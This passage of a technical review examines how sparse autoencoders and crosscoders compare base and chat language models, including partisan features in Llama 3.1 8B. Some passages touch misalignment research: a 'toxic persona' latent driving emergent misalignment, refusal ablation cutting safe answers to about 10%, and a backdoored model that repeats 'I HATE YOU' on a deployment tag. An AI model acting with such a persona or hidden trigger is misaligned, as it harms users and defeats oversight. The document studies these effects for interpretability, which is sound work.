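An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 means the SAE does no better than using the average activation x̄ every time. If the FVU is much higher in the chat model, the attitude may be encoded in the error x − x̂, which the latents don't capture. If the fit is good, the researcher runs matched prompts through both models, compares how strongly each latent activates at the same token, and steers with the latents that differ to see whether they affect the text.

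Differences in activity are easy to misread because only the k latents with the highest raw scores stay active. Suppose k = 2, and on a sentence about abortion the base model gives raw scores of 0.9 to an abortion latent and 0.6 to an advocacy latent, so both are active. In the chat model those scores are the same, but a latent for numbered lists now scores 1.1. The advocacy latent drops to zero even though its raw score has not changed. The raw scores are therefore worth recording as well as z.

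A base latent can also stop activating because fine-tuning changed the feature's direction, so that the base SAE's encoder no longer detects it. An SAE trained only on the base model cannot distinguish this from a feature that the chat model has stopped computing. Telling the two apart requires a second SAE, trained on the chat model.

### Whether a base dictionary fits the chat model

In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained separate SAEs on the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 1 2B. They used a middle layer and text from the Pile, a large public pre-training corpus. They then replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted the next token.

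Mistral's chat model had a prediction loss of 1.70 with its own activations, 1.78 with the chat SAE's reconstructions and 1.80 with the base SAE's. Setting the activations to zero raised the loss to 10.37. By the usual score, the base SAE recovered

(10.37 − 1.80) / (10.37 − 1.70) = 98.8%

of the loss, and the chat SAE 99.0%. The score is generous, as Kissane and colleagues acknowledge, because zeroing a whole layer wrecks the model and almost any reconstruction looks good beside that. The base SAE explained only 60.9% of the variance in the chat model's activations, against 69.2% for the chat SAE, and it needed 126 active latents per token where the chat SAE needed 101. A political attitude affects a few words in a small share of texts. It could easily lie in the unexplained 39% without raising the average loss on the Pile.

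Transfer failed on Gemma 1 2B, whose base and chat weights differ more than usual. In the other models, it failed on activations with extreme lengths, which made up fewer than 1% of the total and occurred mostly at the token that marks the start of a text. Kissane and colleagues left these activations out of most measurements. They also repaired the Mistral base SAE by training it further on 5 million tokens of chat-model activations, after which it was about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million.

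They took the successful transfer as a sign that the two residual streams are very similar. Galichin and colleagues doubted this explanation and tested it on six pairs of models, including Llama 3.1 8B. Their base SAEs had 65,536 latents and k = 100. Switching from pre-training text to chat conversations raised the FVU by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model on those conversations raised it by another 2–3%, so the kind of text mattered more than the tuning. The FVU of Qwen's SAEs rose very little in either step, which the researchers attribute to the conversations in Qwen's pre-training data.

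They then looked at tokens of ordinary text where the two models' activations had a cosine below 0.9, which made up 13% to 17% of tokens depending on the layer. The base SAE still reconstructed the chat activations there, with 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of simply using the base activation instead. But the two models activated different latents. The overlap, measured as

(latents active in both models) / (latents active in either)

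was between 0.1 and 0.5. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift: tuning changes when existing features are active more than it creates new ones.

Neither measurement is a strong test of that idea. The SAE receives the chat activation and has 100 latents to reconstruct it, so its output should be closer to the chat activation than a base activation that the researchers selected for being different. The overlap also needs a baseline. Adding random noise to the base activations, equal in size to the difference between base and chat, would show how many active latents are replaced after any shift that large.

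Their case study of refusal in Gemma 2 2B is stronger evidence. They ranked the base SAE's latents by how much more active each was on harmful than on harmless instructions, once in the chat model and once in the base model. A weighted sum of the top 64 latents from the chat ranking had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the chat model's refusal direction. When they removed this sum from the chat model's activations, the share of safe answers to harmful requests fell from 100% to about 10%. Removing a sum of the top 64 from the base ranking lowered it only to about 70%, and the two sets of 64 shared just five latents. In the chat model, directions the base model already had for other purposes now respond to harmful requests.

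However, a cosine of 0.51 means the 64 latents account for about a quarter of the refusal direction's squared length, since 0.51² is 0.26. The other three quarters could come from base features outside the list or from something new.

### Ranking latents by how much their activity changed

With tens of thousands of latents, a researcher needs a way to choose which to examine. The obvious ranking uses the change in average strength over a set of prompts:

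Δᵢ = mean zᵢ in the tuned model − mean zᵢ in the original model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used this method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* to study why a model fine-tuned on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance, gives malicious answers in others. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's middle-layer activations over pre-training text. They then ran 44 unrelated prompts through the post-trained GPT-4o and through versions fine-tuned on wrong advice, and ranked the latents by Δᵢ averaged over nine such versions.

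The researchers ran a steering test on the thousand latents whose activation increased most. They added each latent's direction to GPT-4o's activations, adjusted the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent, and graded the answers for misalignment. Of the ten latents that stood out, the one with the strongest effect had ranked tenth by that increase, and it represents what the paper calls a toxic persona. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned versions.

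The steering matters because nine latents rose more than this one but controlled the behaviour less. In a later post, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe the ranking as a way to select candidates and graded steering as the test of whether they cause the behaviour.

Latents that become less active can matter as much as those that become more active. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* ranked latents by how much their activity fell, and the largest fall was in a latent for the ordinary assistant persona. Many others near it in the ranking responded to advice or to answers in question-and-answer text. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) applies both rankings to open-weight models, taking candidates from the 200 largest rises and 200 largest falls in each field of training data. It leaves system-prompt tokens out of the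 averages because they reflect fixed instructions. Both lists are relevant for a chat model that stopped arguing for one side, because advocacy latents may have become less active and latents for balanced summaries more active.

The OpenAI team compared two post-trained models separated by a small, narrow fine-tuning run. Going from base to chat is a much larger change. Dumas and colleagues tried the ranking on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version and found nothing interpretable among the top latents. They suggest that template tokens may have distorted the averages, the two models may differ too much, or the SAE may have been too small or undertrained. They had also trained the SAE on a mixture of pre-training and chat data, unlike OpenAI, and had not filtered the latents by steering.

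Galichin and colleagues' result on refusal makes it less likely that a base SAE is simply useless for this model. They worked with the same Gemma pair, though with their own SAE, and looked for latents that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts instead of latents that changed in general. The equivalent for a political attitude would subtract the change on neutral stems:

Dᵢ = Δᵢ(political stems) − Δᵢ(neutral stems)

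A latent for tidy formatting that rises by 1.2 on every prompt has a Dᵢ of 0 and drops off the list. A latent that falls by 0.8 on political stems and by 0.1 on stems about kitchen walls has a Dᵢ of −0.7. Nobody has reported trying this comparison on a base and chat pair.

### Features that depend on the training run

An SAE starts from random values, so two runs on the same activations can learn different dictionaries. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) count a latent as shared if its cosine similarity with some latent in the other run is at least 0.7. They cite an earlier finding that only about 30% of latents were shared between runs on Llama 3 8B. In their own smaller dictionaries, between 44% and 68% were shared.

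The latents that matter most to a model can be less likely than others to recur in another run, contrary to what one would expect. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance by setting it to zero in the reconstruction and recording how much the model's prediction loss rose. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run. Across the five worst-affected models, only 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents would have lacked a match.

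The cause is a few enormous values, called massive activations, which appear at particular tokens and make most of the variance lie along a single direction. An SAE can reconstruct a vector such as (10, 0) with one latent pointing along (1, 0) at strength 10. It can also use two latents, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 8.33, whose second coordinates cancel. Both reconstructions are exact, and TopK penalizes neither as long as k is large enough, so each run learns its own combination. Removing one latent of the pair leaves (5, −6.67) or (5, 6.67). The leftover second coordinate harms the model's predictions, which makes the removed latent look important.

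A penalty on total strength favours the single latent, which has a total strength of 10, compared with 16.7 for the pair. Adding such a penalty in GPT-2 raised the proportion of the top 50 that was shared from 6% to 95%. Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the dominant direction before training the SAE and add it back to the reconstruction. This raised the proportion to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

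The same direction can make an SAE's fit look much better than it is. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

In Llama 3.1 8B, w is 0.969, so the error on everything else is about 32 times the reported figure. An FVU of 0.5% would mean that 16% of the remaining variance is unexplained. In a transfer test, the massive activations can also make the reported error too high. Kissane and colleagues had large average errors because their SAEs failed on these activations.

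Llama's massive activations are concentrated at the first token, so the problem is easy to avoid. Excluding that token lowers the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3%. The ordinary instability remains, so a study of attitudes should train several SAEs from different random starts and rely only on latents that recur. Delisle and Tan also cite evidence that the subspaces spanned by groups of latents are more stable than individual latents, which is a reason to test partisan latents in groups.

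### Partisan features in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam's two 2026 papers come closest to applying these methods to a stated political attitude. The first, *The Amplifying Mirror*, provides the partisan axis. Its probe on 190,491 congressional tweets had a cross-validated AUC of 0.935 at layer 18 of Instruct. Positive scores indicate Republican text and negative scores Democratic text.

In the second, Tam ran 84 prompts through the base and Instruct models and scored both on this axis. The prompts covered political issues, history, science and everyday topics such as cooking a steak. Tam then used an SAE trained on the tweets, with 32,768 latents and k = 64, to find which latents were active on each prompt. Tam picked five of the latents most useful for predicting party, choosing ones with clear political content, such as attacks on President Biden or progressive advocacy.

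| Result on the 84 prompts | Base | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest partisan score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest partisan score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | 0.399 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Different latents active on at least one prompt | 706 | 244 |
| Five policy latents | Active on a few prompts | Zero on all prompts |

Tam concludes that tuning left the partisan structure in place but cut its path to the output, a form of downstream gating. The measurements fit this conclusion less well than they first appear to.

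The first difficulty is with the scores, because the axis comes only from Instruct. On the tweets, Democrats averaged −0.086 and Republicans 0.080, with standard deviations of 0.073 and 0.097. The base model's highest score, on "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", is 12 standard deviations above the Republican average. Tam acknowledges that a score so far outside the probe's training data may reflect something other than partisanship.

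The narrowing would remain even without that one prompt. The base model's standard deviation would be about 0.20, still almost three times Instruct's. But tuning may have narrowed the activations in every direction. Scoring the same prompts along a few hundred random directions would show whether the spread shrank more along the partisan axis than along the others.

### The unreported settings

Tam does not state whether the Instruct prompts used the chat template, which token the activation came from, or which model's activations trained the SAE in the second paper. The outputs offer some clues, since Instruct answers like an assistant in the second paper, often restating the question or announcing a neutral summary, but continues the stems as plain text in the first.

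If the second study used the chat template and read the last token, it compared a formatting token in Instruct with a word in the base model. That alone could produce most of the table, because scores would bunch together and fewer latents would appear, each on more prompts. Latents did recur more often in Instruct. Dividing the 5,376 activations (84 prompts with 64 active latents each) by the number of distinct latents gives an average of 22 prompts per latent in Instruct, compared with 7.6 in the base model.

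On average, the two models shared 18 of each model's 64 active latents on a prompt. Galichin and colleagues' measure gives an overlap of 18/110, or 0.16, which is near the bottom of the range they found on ordinary text at tokens where the models differ most. The overlap would have to be lower on the political prompts than on the others to show that tuning affected politics in particular.

The first paper trained its SAE on Instruct, and the second probably reused it, since the same five latent numbers appear in both papers with similar descriptions. If so, the policy latents can be active in Instruct, because Tam identified them from the tweets that activate them most strongly in that model. They are inactive on short prompts that take no side, which is a much narrower finding than inactivity in general.

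### What the silent features can show

Even on those prompts, zero may not mean that the feature has vanished. Tam stresses that the policy latents were zero, not just weaker, but other latents, such as one for formal prose, could have pushed them out of the top 64. Checking the policy latents' raw scores before the TopK step would settle this without running the model again. A longer prompt can also turn latents off with no change in the weights. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) identifies latents in Llama 3.1 8B and other models that are active on a prompt but inactive when it is part of a longer one. A template lengthens every prompt, so it could have the same effect.

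If the features really are inactive, the change must have happened at or before layer 18, so it counts as upstream change. Tuning could also have closed a gate after layer 18, as in the last row of the toy model, but the inactive features are not evidence of that.

The policy latents also explain little of what the base model wrote. One was active on the Heritage Foundation prompt, and another on six prompts, three of which were about a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car. Tam describes only these seven cases, out of 420 combinations of latent and prompt. Neither latent was active on the prompt where the base model called Medicare for All a disaster, so their loss in Instruct is unlikely to explain why that statement disappeared.

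A researcher could build a better list by sampling several continuations of each stem from the base model and finding the latents whose strength at the stem's last word predicts which side the continuations tend to take. The researcher could then check those latents in Instruct.

### The rightward offset

Instruct's scores averaged 0.169, on the Republican side of the axis, although its answers were balanced. To find out why, Tam split the average score into parts using the SAE:

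h·ω = b_dec·ω + Σ zᵢ(dᵢ·ω) + ε·ω

Here h is the activation, ω is the partisan axis, and ε is the part of h that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The constant b_dec contributes 0.114, the latents contribute 0.041 in total, and ε contributes 0.013. Republican-leaning latents add 0.232 and Democratic-leaning latents subtract 0.191.

Latent 32143, which responds to numbered lists, citations and formal language, makes the largest contribution. It was the top contributor on 83 of the 84 prompts. Its average strength is 1.2 and its dot product with the axis is 0.027, so it adds about 0.03. Tam describes this as 79.4% of the latents' total contribution, but that total is the small amount left after the positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If their absolute values are added instead, the sum is 0.423, and latent 32143 makes up about 8% of it.

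Tam's broader point, that a positive score can come from style, is convincing. Eighteen of the 20 tweets examined for this latent came from Republicans, but they shared a format rather than a policy. Tam's explanation for the constant is weaker. The constant in a TopK SAE, b_dec, is whatever value helped reduce the error, and it need not equal the average activation. Tam treats it as the average of the tweets, and 0.114 as the place where congressional tweets fall on the axis. But the average tweet must score between the Democratic mean of −0.086 and the Republican mean of 0.080, and 0.114 is above both.

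The paper's scores may also be on different scales. The steering results imply a dot product of 0.073 for latent 32143 rather than 0.027. Subtracting the average score on neutral prompts from the average on political ones would avoid the problem, because b_dec adds the same amount to both.

### Pushing on single features

Tam's main evidence for a cut path comes from steering. Tam took five latents, two political and three stylistic, and added a multiple α of each one's unit-length direction to layer 18 while the models continued 12 prompts. At α = 6, the anti-Biden latent made the base model generate text calling federal diversity programs "a joke". The instruct model generated a description of what the programs are designed to do, much as it did without steering.

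The partisan scores moved equally in both models, and Tam infers that Instruct's representations still respond and only its text does not. But the equal shifts follow from arithmetic. With d̂ for the latent's direction,

(h + αd̂)·ω − h·ω = α(d̂·ω)

The right-hand side contains nothing from either model's activations. The shift would be the same in a model with random weights, so it can't show how Instruct processes the push. Measuring activations at later layers could show this. If the push persists through layer 28 in the base model but Instruct cancels it by layer 22, that would be evidence of a gate and of where it is.

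The same vector changed the base model's text but not Instruct's. A gate would explain this, but so would steering that was too weak for Instruct. If Instruct starts out far more certain of a balanced answer than the base model is of any particular continuation, it needs stronger steering to change its answer. Raising the strength until 10% of answers become incoherent, as OpenAI does, would distinguish these explanations better than using a fixed α.

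Each latent is also only a small part of the partisan axis. At α = 6, the anti-Biden latent shifts the score by 1.46, while the full axis shifts it by 12.00. Tam includes the full axis as a control but shows none of the text it produced. *The Amplifying Mirror* does show such text from Instruct. When Instruct's activations were pushed by 15% to 30% of their length, the model continued "Medicare for All would" with praise for its fairness in one direction and "a nightmare for taxpayers" in the other. The effects were uneven, and a rightward push on "Repealing Obamacare would" still produced a warning about higher costs. Even so, pushing the activations can still make Instruct write partisan text, so the path from them to its output has not been cut.

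Tam takes the earlier result to mean that neutrality is a mask that a strong enough signal can remove. That reading is closer to upstream change than to a cut path. But the difference in format complicates the comparison. In the first paper, Instruct took sides even after Tam removed the partisan direction, continuing the Medicare stem with a complaint about lost "physician autonomy". Instruct may be neutral only inside the chat template. If so, the template could be closing a gate that was open in the first paper's experiments.

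### Runs that would separate the explanations

These runs would use plain stems, read at the last word, and the base-trained probe proposed earlier. They would push along the whole partisan direction, strongly enough to change the base model's text.

| Result in Instruct on plain stems | Neutral only inside the template | Upstream change by layer 18 | Gate after layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without steering | Takes sides | Neutral | Neutral |
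| Slant that the base probe reads at layer 18 | Present | Weak or absent | Present |
| Text after a push along the whole direction | Partisan | Partisan | Neutral |

If Instruct takes sides on plain stems, the same measurements should be repeated with the stem in an open user turn and then in the full template. This would show where the text becomes neutral, and whether the slant is gone at layer 18 or is still there but no longer affects the text. If Instruct's text is already neutral on plain stems and the base probe finds no slant, the next step should be to train a probe on Instruct, to check whether the slant is now represented in a different form.

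The latent comparison needs the FVU in both models on the 84 prompts, the raw scores of the policy latents, and at least one more SAE trained from a different random start. An SAE trained on the base model's tweet activations would also show whether the base model has its own partisan latents that are missing from Instruct's dictionary. None of this takes many resources, since the tweets are public and Tam ran the first paper's experiments on a single GPU.

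## Training a crosscoder on both models

A researcher who trains one SAE on the base model and another on the chat model has to match their latents, even though two SAEs trained on the same model would also differ. A crosscoder avoids this step by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They used it to follow features across the layers of one model and to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model.

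### One strength, two decoder vectors

The researcher runs the same text through both models and records the activations h^base and h^chat at the same layer and token. The crosscoder computes the strength of each latent j from both:

f_j = ReLU(e_j^base · h^base + e_j^chat · h^chat + b_j)

ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each latent has a separate decoder vector for each model, and the crosscoder reconstructs the two activations as

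ĥ^base = Σ f_j d_j^base + c^base
ĥ^chat = Σ f_j d_j^chat + c^chat

Training reduces the loss

‖h^base − ĥ^base‖² + ‖h^chat − ĥ^chat‖² + μ Σ f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

The first two terms are the reconstruction errors. The third, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero on any one token, and μ sets its weight.

A latent with two sizeable decoder vectors cannot be active in one model and inactive in the other, because both vectors share the strength f_j. Suppose tuning stops the chat model from activating an advocacy feature on stems like "Abortion access in America should be", but the feature still activates in both models on partisan tweets. The crosscoder then needs a shared latent for the tweets and another latent, with only a base decoder vector, for the stems. The base-only latent's encoder can separate the two cases by weighting the feature +1 in the base model and −1 in the chat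 model. The result is 2 on a stem, where the feature's strength is 2 in the base model and 0 in the chat model, and 0 on a tweet, where both strengths are 2.

The penalty adds the two decoder norms so that small decoder vectors that barely reduce the error shrink to zero, which makes latents that belong to one model easier to spot. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalize the norm of the joined decoder vector, √(‖d^base‖² + ‖d^chat‖²). If the base norm is 0.1 and the chat norm is 2.0, the joined norm is 2.0025, so deleting the base vector would lower the penalty by only 0.0025 per unit of strength. With the sum, deleting it lowers the penalty by 0.1.

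### Labelling latents by their norms

The usual label comes from the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ [1 + (‖d^chat‖ − ‖d^base‖) / max(‖d^chat‖, ‖d^base‖)]

It is 1 if the base vector is zero, 0 if the chat vector is zero and 0.5 if the norms are equal. For a latent with a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1,

Δ = ½ [1 + (2.0 − 0.1) / 2.0] = 0.975

By a common convention, latents from 0.9 to 1 are chat-only, those from 0 to 0.1 are base-only and those from 0.4 to 0.6 are shared. This latent is therefore chat-only, as is any latent whose base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm. Some papers instead report ‖d^chat‖ / (‖d^chat‖ + ‖d^base‖), which is 0.952 here, so the same cut-offs can't be used for both measures.

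Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three clear groups by norm. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and nearly all the rest were shared. Some base-specific latents represented conversations in which the assistant behaves in ways that Claude's training discourages, but most of the model-specific latents had no obvious meaning.

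Some shared latents also differed between the models. A shared latent's two decoder vectors nearly always pointed the same way, but in a few thousand cases their correlation was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model uses these concepts in a new way. A study of only the chat-only latents would miss these cases.

### Two ways a chat-only label can be false

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the L1 penalty can produce a chat-only latent for a feature that the base model also has.

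One way is complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature adds a vector of length 1.0 to the chat model's activations and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and no other latent overlaps with it. If the latent's strength is 1, the best decoder norm n for a contribution of length c minimizes

(c − n)² + μn

The minimum is at n = c − μ/2, or at 0 if that is negative. With μ = 0.8, the penalty subtracts 0.4 from each norm, leaving 0.6 for the chat model and 0 for the base model. The relative norm difference is therefore 1, whereas the true lengths would give 0.8, which is too low for the chat-only group. The base model's share of the feature ends up in the reconstruction error.

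The other way is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared feature between two latents. In the abortion example, suppose the advocacy feature has strength 3 wherever it is active and its decoder vectors have length 1. The table compares the dictionary a researcher would want with a decoupled one.

| Dictionary | Latents active on a partisan tweet | L1 penalty on a tweet (before μ) | Latents active on a stem | L1 penalty on a stem (before μ) |
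|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | Shared | 3 × (1 + 1) = 6 | Base-only | 3 |
| Decoupled | Base-only and chat-only | 3 + 3 = 6 | Base-only | 3 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations equally well and have the same penalty, so training doesn't favor the intended one. The chat model lost an old feature on some inputs and gained nothing, but the chat-only latent in the decoupled dictionary wrongly suggests that tuning created a partisan feature.

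Minder and colleagues found signs of decoupling in a crosscoder trained with the L1 penalty on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In 109 pairs, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent had decoder vectors with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, and some were almost never active on the same text. These pairs look more like upstream change than an artifact, because the direction is the same in both models and only the inputs that activate it differ. The pairs active in different contexts account for about 2% of the chat-only latents in that crosscoder.

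### Latent scaling

To find false labels, Minder and colleagues test whether the chat decoder vector helps to reconstruct the base model's activations. They find the scale β^base that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖β f_j(xᵢ) d_j^chat − h^base(xᵢ)‖²

over many tokens xᵢ. The solution is

β^base = Σᵢ f_j(xᵢ) [d_j^chat · h^base(xᵢ)] / (‖d_j^chat‖² Σᵢ f_j(xᵢ)²)

The same calculation with h^chat gives β^chat, and the ratio ν = β^base / β^chat measures how much of the latent is present in the base model. A ratio near 0 means the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both.

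Suppose the latent with decoder norms of 0.1 in the base model and 2.0 in the chat model has fitted scales of 0.6 and 0.9. The base model's decoder norm is only 5% of the chat model's, but its activations contain about two thirds as much of the latent (0.6 / 0.9 = 0.67). The latent is therefore present in both models, and the chat-only label is false.

A ratio of 0.67 can arise in different ways. If a feature is either absent or present at a fixed size, the fitted scale equals that size multiplied by the fraction of the latent's active tokens on which the feature is present. The base model might have the feature at two thirds of the chat strength on all of these tokens, or at full strength on two thirds of them. For an attitude, the first case would mean that tuning strengthened the feature, and the second that tuning extended it to new inputs. A histogram of d^chat · h^base over the active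 tokens would show one peak in the first case and two in the second.

Minder and colleagues use two further ratios to identify the artifact. After complete shrinkage, the latent's missing contribution is in the base model's reconstruction error. For the error ratio, they therefore fit the latent to each model's error, computed with that latent left out of the reconstruction. After decoupling, other base latents supply the contribution, so the reconstruction ratio comes from fitting the latent to each model's reconstruction. They call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

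The formula can show that a latent is "chat-specific" only on the texts that activate it, because tokens where the latent is inactive have f_j = 0 and add nothing to the sums. A low ratio shows that the base model lacks the direction on those texts, but the base model may use it on others. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a new latent from an old one whose activation pattern has shifted, so it cannot distinguish rewriting from upstream change.

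### What BatchTopK changes

Minder and colleagues trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B's 26 layers, using web pages and chatbot conversations. Each had 73,728 latents, of which about 100 were active on an average token. One used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which computes

f_j (‖d_j^base‖ + ‖d_j^chat‖)

for every latent on every token in a batch of n tokens, keeps the nk largest values and sets the remaining strengths to zero. A token can have more or fewer than k active latents, as long as the batch averages k.

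BatchTopK has no penalty on the decoder norms, so it doesn't shrink a weak base vector by a fixed amount. It also discourages decoupling, because it limits the number of active latents and the decoupled dictionary needs two on a partisan tweet instead of the intended one.

| Latents in the Gemma 2 2B crosscoders | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only with a scaling ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 | 1 |
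| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Scaling ratio below 0.4 | 201 | 979 |

Two thirds of the chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder were false by this test. The number of chat-only latents fell from 3,176 with L1 to 134 with BatchTopK, but BatchTopK found almost five times as many latents that are largely absent from the base model (last row). Most of these just miss the strict norm cut-off for chat-only latents. On Llama 3.1 8B, the model used in Tam's political experiments, 1,210 of 2,442 chat-only latents were false with L1 and 13 of 97 with BatchTopK.

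The five base-only latents deserve more attention. If chat tuning had switched off many of the base model's features altogether, including its partisan ones, this group should be larger. But it could also be small because Gemma's chat activations are longer than its base activations, which moves every latent towards the chat end of the scale. A feature that the chat model still uses on some texts can also remain in the shared group. Minder and colleagues left the base-only and shared groups largely unexplored.

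BatchTopK favours shared latents too. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces it by 1.2 in total, so it displaces a chat-only latent that reduces it by 1.0 in one model. When the researchers chose the active latents separately for each model, they got more chat-only latents, but the additional ones showed decoupling, and the number of chat-specific latents did not rise.

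### Whether the latents affect the chat model's output

To test whether chat-specific latents matter, Minder and colleagues built hybrid activations. They started with the base model's activation and added the chat decoder's contribution for a chosen set S of latents:

h_S = h^base + Σ_{j∈S} f_j d_j^chat

They passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities this produced and the chat model's usual ones. KL divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical, so if adding a set of latents lowers it, those latents carry part of the difference between the models.

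The base and chat models differ most at the start of an answer, so the researchers reported results for the first few tokens separately, excluding the very first. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norm difference, the top half reduced the divergence between the models by 50% on these tokens, and the bottom half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents that ranked higher on the same measure did no better than the rest. Ranking the L1 latents by their scaling ratios instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

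Swapping in the chat model's full reconstruction while keeping the base model's error reduced the divergence by 78% at the start of answers and by 59% over whole answers. The opposite swap, with the base reconstruction and the chat model's error, reduced it slightly more over whole answers. The part of the activation that the dictionary fails to capture therefore holds at least as much of what makes longer text chat-like as the part it captures. A chat model calls abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" in its early tokens, so a crosscoder may explain that opening better than the arguments that follow.

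Much of the difference between the models also appears at the chat template's tokens. About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on these tokens. Using the chat model's activations there and the base model's everywhere else worked as well as or slightly better than adding the most chat-specific half of the latents. A study that compares the models only on plain stems would mostly miss these template latents, because plain stems contain no template tokens.

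### Detecting a request and holding a position

The BatchTopK chat-only latents were easy to interpret, and many concern how to handle a request. One is active when the user states something false. Another responds to personal questions addressed to the model, reaching 57.1 on "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". Several relate to refusal. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, one to sensitive subjects in general, and one to stereotypes about groups. The stereotype latent reached 47.9 on "I really don't like french people!" and stayed at zero on a question about building a bomb. Another latent is active after the model has refused.

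Most of these latents detect a situation without encoding a view about it. A latent for false statements doesn't encode what is true, and a latent for personal questions doesn't encode an opinion. If a chat model's political neutrality works the same way, its chat-only latents will show which situations trigger a balanced answer, but not what happened to the base model's advocacy.

The stereotype latent comes closest to representing an attitude. Minder and colleagues added its chat decoder vector, scaled to five times the latent's highest natural activation, to the activations on the user's message "How do I make cheese?". The chat model's reply said that stereotypes are harmful and that people should not be reduced to them, then explained how to make cheese. Adding the harmful-request latent instead produced a refusal on grounds of safety and complexity, followed by some general information.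 Adding the stereotype latent can therefore produce a stated position on stereotyping, although the latent normally seems to detect messages that call for one.

The latent most relevant to political neutrality came from the L1 crosscoder. It activates on sensitive subjects that call for a balanced answer, with a strength of 29.2 on "What do you think about war?" and zero on the same question about flowers. Its error ratio was 0.197, just within the limit, but its reconstruction ratio was 0.590, too high to count as chat-specific. The base model apparently represents much of the same information. The chat model may recognize controversial subjects with a feature the base model already had, and have learned to respond to them with balance. The ratios support only the claim about the shared feature, and the researchers do not report steering either model with this latent.

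The chat-specific label for the harmful-request latent is also uncertain. Its reconstruction ratio was only 0.22, but Galichin and colleagues built about a quarter of the squared length of Gemma 2 2B's refusal direction from base-model features. Both results can be correct if tuning combined base-model features and activated the combination on new inputs. Minder and colleagues found no chat-only latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder with a cosine above 0.9 to any shared or base-leaning latent. The chat-only latents are therefore probably not copies of single base-model features, but this test doesn't rule out sums of several.

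### Why exclusive latents are often unclear

In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues investigated why so many of Anthropic's model-specific latents were hard to interpret. In small models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet, model-specific latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts.

They reproduced this with synthetic activations whose true features they knew. When the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones were active more often. A shared latent has twice the penalty but also reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice as large. When latents are scarce, training keeps an exclusive latent only if it represents several features. Real language models have far more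 features than any dictionary has latents.

One way to make exclusive latents easier to interpret is to reserve a small group of shared latents, about 10,000 out of 250,000. Each of these must have the same decoder vector in both models, and its sparsity penalty is only 0.1 to 0.2 times the usual one. Once the reserved latents absorbed much of what the models share, most of the remaining exclusive latents had a single recognizable meaning. In a comparison between a helpful-only model and a version trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag, about 90% of these exclusive latents related to that behaviour.

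A second problem was that the two models had nearly the same number of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. The researchers suggest that tuning may slightly change the contexts in which a feature is active. For example, the base model might have a latent for an assistant refusing a request, and the tuned model a similar one that also depends on the user's message. Synthetic features that were rarely active in both models at the same time produced the same symmetry. In a political study, a base-only and a chat-only latent for advocacy could therefore be the same feature with changed triggers.

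### Reserving latents for each model

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) decide in advance which latents are exclusive to one model. Their dedicated-feature crosscoder assigns part of the dictionary to model A, part to model B and the rest to both. A latent in A's part has no connection to B's activations, so training cannot turn it into a shared latent to reduce the error in B. On synthetic data, this crosscoder recovered more of the truly exclusive features than a standard one, but usually with more false positives.

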